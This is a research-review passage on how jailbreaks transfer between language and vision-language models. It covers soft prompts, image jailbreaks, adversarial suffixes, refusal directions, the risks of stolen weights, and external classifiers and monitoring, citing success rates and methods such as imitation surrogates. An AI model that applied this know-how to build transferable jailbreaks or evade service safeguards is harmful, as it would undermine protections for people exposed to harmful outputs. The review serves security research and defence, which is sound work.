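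The researchers used eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A vector fits only models whose embeddings have the same length, so the researchers grouped the models by embedding length (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120) and tested transfer within each group. A separate language model rated each answer to a held-out harmful request from 1 to 5, with higher scores for answers that were both harmful and helpful. The vast majority of soft prompts that jailbroke the model they were built on failed on the others.

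This evidence is weaker than the result for classifiers because success on the source model varied strongly between random starts, and a soft prompt that fails on that model provides no evidence about transfer. Gupta and colleagues list this instability among the limits of their study.

Jailbreaks made of ordinary text behaved differently from soft prompts. The researchers built eight, each on a pair of models, and tested each on 14 others. All eight transferred, though how well depended on the target model. Two models may store the word "letter" as unrelated vectors, but each has learned to process its own vector, so both interpret the text in much the same way. The comparison with soft prompts isn't controlled, because the text jailbreaks used two surrogates at a time and a different set of models. Using text doesn't guarantee transfer either, since *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from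 Shared Representations* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) links the success of text jailbreaks also to how closely two models' representations align.

### Thirteen variants of one model

The main exception was models fine-tuned from the same base model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets for up to 800 steps each and saved a copy every 200 steps, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts built on one variant regularly worked on others, including variants trained on a different dataset, and many were as successful on those variants as on the one they were built on.

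The researchers fed the models 100 passages of web text and used two measures to compare their internal features. Cosine similarity compares the two models' feature vectors for the same passage, number by number. CKA, which Klause and Bunzel used on image classifiers, compares the two models' patterns of similarities among all 100 passages.

| Pairs of models | Soft prompts transfer | Cosine similarity | CKA |
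|---|---|---|---|
| Variants of one Llama model | often | above 0.9 | above 0.99 |
| Independently developed | rarely | below 0.05 | about 0.4 to 0.99 |

Cosine similarity completely separates related models from unrelated ones, while the two groups' CKA scores overlap. Some unrelated models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, but soft prompts didn't transfer between unrelated models.

The proof shows why CKA can't determine whether a representation-space attack will transfer. Rotating all of a model's features leaves the similarities among them unchanged, so a network and its rotated copy have a CKA of 1. Cosine similarity, however, depends on the axes. It is 0 for networks A and B in the example, where the vector that did the most damage to A did none to B. Gupta and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models' representations converge as models grow, which might make representation-space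 attacks transfer more widely. By their own proof, convergence would help only if the axes also aligned, because attacks could fail to transfer between models whose representations were identical except for a rotation.

However, the 13 variants don't isolate cosine similarity as the cause. After at most 800 steps of fine-tuning, they presumably still share most of their behaviour and have nearly the same embeddings, which is where the soft prompt enters. Any measure of closeness to the parent model would probably have separated the groups as well. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues called geometric alignment one property that is enough for transfer and said there might be others. They described their similarity measures as heuristics that nobody had proved sufficient to predict transfer.

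*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues that alignment between models' representations determines whether attacks transfer. It reports that aligning two models' representations restores transfer for attacks on language models' internal features. This is better evidence than the comparison of variants because the experiment changes alignment directly.

### Image jailbreaks that stay with one model

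*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that jailbreaks hidden in images mostly don't transfer between vision-language models, which answer in text about an image and a written prompt. These models are the hardest case for a simple division between inputs and representations, because an image is an input, and under that division a jailbreak hidden in one should transfer.

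They studied more than 40 openly available models. In most of them, a vision encoder turns the image into features, a small network called a projector converts these into vectors like a language model's embeddings, and a language model processes them along with the text. An image built on one model always jailbroke that model across many different requests, but it had little or no effect on any other. Transfer did not improve when models shared a vision encoder or a language model, or when the image was built on eight models at once, although a single image could jailbreak all eight. Attacks on classifiers, by contrast, transfer much better when they use several surrogates.

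The researchers then tried easier cases, starting with four models that had identical initial weights and differed only in how much extra image data they had seen. An image built on one raised the score for harmful and helpful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training of a single model mostly removed the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through the data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above its normal rate of 30%. There was no transfer to a model whose projector had gone through a separate first stage of training. Images built on eight models closely related to the target scored near the maximum, except against that two-stage model. Schaeffer and colleagues say that serious efforts to find transferable image jailbreaks largely failed, but stress that they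 don't claim such jailbreaks are impossible.

Gupta and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Schaeffer's, blame the projector for the failed transfer. Each model trains its own projector, so the same image reaches two language models as unrelated vectors and acts more like a perturbation of the model's representations than like text. They found low cosine similarity between models' features just after the projector. When they skipped the image and altered those features directly, attacking only the language model, the changes did transfer to other models.

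That second result fits their explanation, but it undermines the claim that changes to inputs transfer between models and changes to representations don't, because here the representation change transferred and the input change failed. The transfer happened at a layer where the models' features had low cosine similarity, so feature similarity isn't a complete test of whether a vector will transfer.

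Unrelated vectors can't fully explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer either. In the example, the altered image moves A's features by (−1, 0) and B's by (0, −1). These directions are perpendicular, but both scores fall equally because each network computes its score along its own axes. Image classifiers also have unaligned features, and adversarial images still transfer between them. For an image jailbreak to fail to transfer, the two models must respond differently to the image, which means they compute different functions of it. Separately trained projectors could well cause this for images unlike any in training, particularly when the language models behind them are nearly the same and require similar vectors.

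The projector explanation also applies only to models with a projector. Gupta and colleagues didn't test early-fusion models, which process images and text in a single network from the start. They note that an earlier study found image jailbreaks transfer poorly between these models too, and they suspect these models also represent images in dissimilar ways.

### A rival explanation and a contrary result

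Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, explain the failures as something closer to the older idea of overfitting to the surrogate. In their tests, an image jailbreak stopped working after a change of only 0.0002 to the weights of the model it was built on, so it was unlikely to work on a different model. They also blended the features of a jailbreak image with those of a natural image at various layers. The jailbreak still worked with 40% natural features at the 31st layer, but at the 11th it needed more than 90% of its own features.

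They conclude that these images rely on model-specific features in the early layers. Research on classifiers usually treats early features as shared between networks, but the early layers here come soon after the projector, so the finding could be compatible with Gupta and colleagues' account. However, the blending test measures how fragile the attack is inside one model and doesn't compare features between models. An attack designed to correct the problem brought modest gains, raising success on three unseen models by 2 to 9 percentage points on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

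*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reported a larger gain. The researchers built one image on a single model and tried it on five other open models with AdvBench requests. The average success rate was 52%, compared with 6% for the plain requests. On three small commercial models (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), the average success rate rose from 20% to 32% on a milder set of requests.

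Part of the increase comes from wording that accompanies the image. In a test on four of the open models, the text alone succeeded about 26% of the time and the text with the image 58%. Nearly all of the text-only successes came from one weakly protected model, LLaVA-1.6, which complied with 91% of requests without the image. On the other three, the text alone averaged 4% and the combination 46%, so adding the image accounted for most of the success on those models. Cui and colleagues don't report text-only results for the commercial models, so the text could account for much of that 12-point gain.

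The result on open models is hard to reconcile with the view that image jailbreaks can't transfer without aligned representations, since the victims included models from separate families. Cui and colleagues didn't measure alignment, so some of the models may have had more similar representations than their origins suggest. They attribute the earlier failures to images that overfit a single surrogate, as Dong and colleagues did for classifiers in 2017. The result on open models also weakens a suggestion in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* that misaligned connections between a model's parts serve as a natural defence.

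Researchers still usually start from the premise that transfer is weak. In October 2026, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues) listed weak transfer as one of three main limitations of image jailbreaks. Its attack beat an earlier method by about 25 points on GPT-5.6 and 27 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it relies on small classifiers trained to predict how each target model responds. Because these classifiers learn from the target's answers, the attack doesn't rely on transfer alone.

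## Language-model jailbreaks and stolen weights

A language model's internal features help to predict which text jailbreaks will transfer to another model. Support for feature-level attacks on images comes from comparisons that change only the attack's objective and keep the same surrogate and victim models, but no public study appears to have done this for jailbreaks. Transfer is also less important than it may seem when weights are stolen, because an attacker with an exact copy of a model hardly needs it.

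### How text differs from images

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Image attacks such as I-FGSM follow the gradient in small steps, for example by raising a pixel value from 120 to 121. An attacker can only replace one token with another, and the effect of that larger change can differ greatly from what the gradient predicts. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, blame this mismatch for the limited success of gradient-based jailbreaks, even when the attacker has the model's weights.

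Adversarial text is hard to search for because there is no smooth path from one version of a text to the next. The number of possible texts is not the obstacle. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ texts of ten tokens, which is far fewer than the possible variations of a photograph when each pixel value can change by at most 16/255.

Text also has no natural equivalent of the pixel cap. An altered photograph has to look like the original, while a jailbreak can be any text that gets the model to answer the request. Researchers can limit how many tokens an attacker adds, but even a short addition can change the meaning completely. They compare image attacks by testing which objective makes the best use of a fixed cap, and it's unclear what the equivalent comparison would be for text.

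An attack's success is also harder to check on a language model than on a classifier, which simply returns one of 1,000 labels. A language model writes a long answer, usually with some randomness, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. It may also sound compliant without providing anything useful. Researchers mostly use another language model, called the judge, to read the answers.

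The judges used to label jailbreak responses can be badly wrong. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 150 small models failed to refuse a jailbreak prompt. The average was 52.8% according to the main judge's labels, but the researchers lowered the estimate to 27.8% after auditing a sample of those labels.

If success requires a harmful and useful answer, a jailbreak is more like a targeted attack than an untargeted one, since nonsense counts as a failure. The advantage of feature-level attacks on image classifiers was less reliable when the attacks were targeted, which is a reason for caution in applying the image results to jailbreaks.

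### Jailbreak strength and similar models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested the same jailbreaks on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 adversarial prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 1, with high scores for answers that were both helpful and harmful.

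They defined a jailbreak's strength as the average of the ten scores and its success as the highest. If a model refuses nine times and gives one answer that scores 0.9, the strength is 0.09 and the success is 0.9. A study that collects only one answer per prompt would probably miss this jailbreak.

The researchers compared two models' representations using 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they listed the 100 others that the first model represented most similarly, then made the same list for the second model. The similarity is the number of entries the two lists share, divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. If each pair of lists has 50 entries in common, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

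Like CKA, this measure ignores rotations, which makes it better suited to text jailbreaks than to soft prompts.

Angell and colleagues then measured how well a jailbreak's strength on the surrogate predicts its success on the victim. Their score is the chance that a prompt that worked on the victim was stronger on the surrogate than one that failed, so guessing would score 50%. They averaged the score over both directions for each pair of models.

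No pair of highly similar models had a low score. Some dissimilar pairs also had high scores, so high similarity doesn't seem necessary for strength to carry over. Similarity and score were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The score measures how well strength ranks the prompts, not how many transfer. A victim that resists 99% of the prompts could still get a high score if the remaining 1% were the strongest on the surrogate. The researchers also used representations from the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

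The finding about strength seems to conflict with the image results, where extra I-FGSM steps made attacks stronger on the surrogate but weaker on other models. This is probably because the image attacks overfitted the surrogate, while Angell and colleagues' main test used a fixed set of prompts. A prompt that works well without being tailored to a model probably exploits something many models share.

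Similar models also tend to come from the same family, so shared training data could explain both their similarity and the transfer between them. To test similarity more directly, the researchers trained three surrogates to imitate the harmless answers of a victim from a different family. This made the surrogates' representations more similar to the victim's, with the similarity measure rising from 0.28 to 0.42 for one pair. Both known jailbreaks and new ones built on the retrained surrogates then transferred better.

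This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. The experiment shows that a closer imitation makes a better surrogate, but it doesn't establish that the representations are the reason. Imitation also changes a model's answers, and transfer didn't closely follow similarity as training went on. Angell and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because they measured similarity at only one layer.

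### Moving away from refusal

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for signals inside a single model. They studied adversarial suffixes, which are short, usually nonsensical strings that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. They generated 10,000 suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 requests. Their judge was more reliable than Chang and colleagues' and agreed with a human reader on 98.65% of 2,000 answers.

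The measurements rely on a "refusal direction", which earlier research had found in several language models. It is the difference between a model's average features for harmful prompts and its average features for harmless ones, at one layer. Adding this vector to the features makes a model refuse harmless requests, while subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful requests less often.

Adding a suffix to a request changes the model's features for that request. Ball and colleagues split this change into a push away from refusal and a sideways shift perpendicular to the refusal direction. If the refusal direction is (1, 0) and a suffix moves the features from (5, 1) to (2, 3), the push is 3 and the sideways shift is 2.

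They then tried each suffix on the same model with the 99 requests it wasn't made for. The table shows, for each measurement separately, the factor by which the odds of success changed when that measurement rose by one standard deviation.

| Model | Push away from refusal | Sideways shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 13 | 4.2 |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 18 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 35 | 13 |
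| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3.6 | 2.9 |

A larger push was associated with more success on every model. The sideways shift was less consistently related to success. When all the measurements were analyzed together, a larger sideways shift was associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted transfer between them.

The push away from refusal may be too closely tied to compliance itself to explain much about why a model complies. A model that is about to comply will presumably show a weaker refusal signal, whatever the reason. Inkawhich and colleagues' "disruption" measure for images had the same problem.

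These results also mostly concern transfer between requests on one model. Ball and colleagues analysed transfer between models for only one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Suffixes built on Llama transferred to Qwen more often than the reverse. An increase of one standard deviation in push multiplied the odds of success from Llama to Qwen by 3.8, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to find any significant effect.

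The similarity between Llama and Qwen is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this asymmetry. How well the victim resists jailbreaks must matter too, and Llama 3.2 was the harder of the two to jailbreak. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, so their main score would not show a difference like this.

### Predicting transfer isn't the same as improving it

An internal signal can predict transfer without being a good target for an attack. If some jailbreaks work because many models misclassify them as ordinary requests, those jailbreaks would both weaken the refusal signal and transfer well. A jailbreak optimized only to weaken the signal might instead exploit a quirk of the surrogate and fail on other models.

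Something similar happened with images, where a larger feature change helped only if its direction was good too.

Ball and colleagues tested whether an internal signal could improve an attack, but only on Llama 3.2 and 20 requests. Rewarding a larger push during the search raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, but giving the reward too much weight lowered it below 1.4%. In a smaller test, rewarding a larger sideways shift raised the rate from 1.5% to 2.7% at best. The researchers tried six versions of each reward, so part of the best version's lead may be due to chance. They tested the suffixes on the same model they used to build them, so the results don't show better transfer to other models.

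Li and colleagues (2024) borrowed ideas from image transfer attacks, including ILA, to improve the search for jailbreaks. They measured success mainly on the model under attack. In their one small test on another model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, their method succeeded 45.2% of the time on average, compared with 38.3% for the standard method.

That test is the closest published counterpart to the image comparisons, but it is weak evidence. It used only one surrogate model, one victim model and 100 requests. The attack also combined more than one idea, so the gain can't be attributed to intermediate features. Success rates varied widely over ten runs, from 24% to 48% for the standard method and from 35% to 81% for the new one.

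Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, report that using internal signals from a released model improved jailbreak transfer to its fine-tuned versions. Because the target models were derived from the surrogate, the result provides little evidence about transfer between separately developed models.

Any internal objective would also have to outperform output objectives, which already transfer in some cases. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which suffixes built on two open models succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and the first Claude. Those suffixes were built using an output objective, raising the probability that the model would begin by agreeing to the request. The target models are now several generations old, and Angell and colleagues describe transfer to heavily safety-trained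 models as inconsistent.

### What an exact copy gives an attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, examines how AI developers can protect their models' weights from theft. It concludes that someone who obtains the weights can feasibly use the model "without restrictions or monitoring". They would need to know the model's architecture, which is harder to protect than the weights, and pay for computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for a model of the time. Stealing the weights avoids the far larger cost of training, which RAND gave as a reported $78 million for GPT-4.

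The most direct danger of theft is therefore that the thief can put harmful requests to the copy itself. This requires no transfer, and the developer can't see the requests or cut off access. The copy still has its safety training, but the thief can train it further, which Angell and colleagues note can weaken a model's refusals. An attacker would have reason to return to the developer's service only for something the copy lacks, such as computing power, connected tools or a newer model.

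If the deployed model is identical to the stolen copy, a jailbreak that works on one should work about as well on the other. The attacker then has white-box access, and with that access ordinary output attacks on image classifiers already succeed nearly every time. ILA improved transfer but made some attacks less successful on the surrogate, so there is little reason to expect a feature-level objective to help when the copy is exact.

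A stolen copy of a model may answer differently from the deployed service, even with identical weights. The service may add its own instructions to each prompt, run the model at a different numerical precision or send some requests to another model. These differences could make a jailbreak developed on the copy less reliable against the service, but they are probably much smaller than the differences between separately trained models.

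RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples were models from Meta and Mistral, which leaked in 2023 and 2024. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues point out that developers can keep weights on secured central servers, while the know-how behind a model is spread across people, documents and conversations.

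RAND's framework for securing model weights has five levels. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3. That level should stop criminal groups, but not skilled hackers working for a government.

A company can also copy a model's behaviour by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports a warning about this from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The new model has different weights, so jailbreaks built on it would still have to transfer to the original. Angell and colleagues' imitation experiment suggests that such a model could be a better surrogate than an unrelated one, though their surrogates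 and targets were all open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

### When the deployed model changes

After a model's weights are stolen, the developer can keep updating the deployed model, but the stolen copy stays the same. As the two diverge, it again matters how well jailbreaks found on the copy transfer to the deployed model. Chang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how well jailbreaks transfer when a developer repeats the last stage of training or all of it.

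The researchers started with 25 collections of pretraining data and took three models pretrained separately on each. They gave two copies of every model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. This produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often each model failed to refuse.

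The first column of results is the correlation between two models' non-refusal rates across all prompts, corrected for the randomness of sampled answers. The second is the chance that a prompt that got past one model at least 90% of the time also got past the other at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
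| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating the safety training hardly changed which jailbreak prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining had a much larger effect, even with the same data, and changing the data as well added only a little more.

Of 91 jailbreak templates, the most effective against one model was also the most effective against the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. Two new runs with one model's original random seed and data didn't fully reproduce its weaknesses. The average correlation was only 0.844, probably because small differences in computation build up during training.

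This suggests that if a developer's weights were stolen, repeating the safety training on the same base model would leave most known jailbreaks working. Pretraining a new model would change more, but it would not be a complete defence. On the tenth of prompts that worked best against one model, the non-refusal rate was only about 7% lower for a model from another run with the same data.

The correlations also make separately trained models look more alike than they are. Almost every model refuses the plainest harmful requests and complies when the strongest templates are used, which raises all the correlations. For one subset of prompts, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and request. This widened the gap between the first two kinds of pair from 0.210 to 0.525.

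The researchers' results may not hold for large commercial models. They found the same pattern at 150 million and 300 million parameters, but tested no model above 1 billion. Their "update" also changed only the order of the safety examples. A real update would probably use new data and include examples of known jailbreaks, so a developer would probably see a correlation below 0.984.

The prompts also came from public collections. An attacker with stolen weights could tailor jailbreaks to the copy, and tailored image attacks tend to overfit their surrogate. If tailored jailbreaks also overfit, they might stop working after a smaller model update than it would take to stop the public prompts. The feature-level advantage, if it exists for text, could matter for these tailored jailbreaks, but nobody appears to have tested it.

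A model's weaknesses might also help its developer recognise a stolen copy that someone else is running. Using a random set of 50 prompts, Chang and colleagues matched a model to another from the same pretraining run 98% of the time, out of 75 possible runs. However, they tested only models with the same safety training in a different order, and a thief could change a copy much more than that.

### Safeguards outside the weights

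A commercial language-model service may use classifiers to check requests and answers, monitoring to spot suspicious patterns of use, and account controls to limit or ban users. These safeguards are separate from the model's weights, so an attacker who steals only the weights can't test a jailbreak against them in private. A prompt that always works on the stolen copy could still fail on the service because a classifier blocks the answer. Repeated attempts on the service could also expose the attacker.

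Angell and colleagues recommend safeguards of this kind because safety training alone leaves a model exposed to attacks developed on an imitation of it. An external classifier can check a finished answer, and the developer can update it without retraining the main model. Attackers usually don't have a copy of the classifier, so even someone with an exact copy of the language model needs an attack that transfers to the classifier. This protection is weaker if the thief also takes the classifier's weights.

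These safeguards protect only the service and don't stop anyone from using the stolen copy, so security against theft and safeguards against misuse can't replace each other. RAND's report covers security against theft, but not misuse of legitimate access or plans for limiting harm after a theft.

Defenders can also use similarities between models. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares models by their answers and uses results from already-tested models to predict how vulnerable a new one is. It also studies defences that put examples of refusals in the prompt. Optimising these defences on a few representative models gave most of the benefit of optimising them separately for every model.

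No public study appears to have tested jailbreaks built on stolen weights against the guarded service the weights came from. Tan and colleagues came closest. They found that jailbreaks transferred best to fine-tuned versions of the model they were built on, but their experiments used openly released models, and the attacker had no access to a live service. A developer could run the full test privately, since it has both the weights and the safeguards. The result would depend on the classifiers, monitoring and account controls as well as the model, so a jailbreak's success rate on an exact copy of the model would poorly predict its success on the service.
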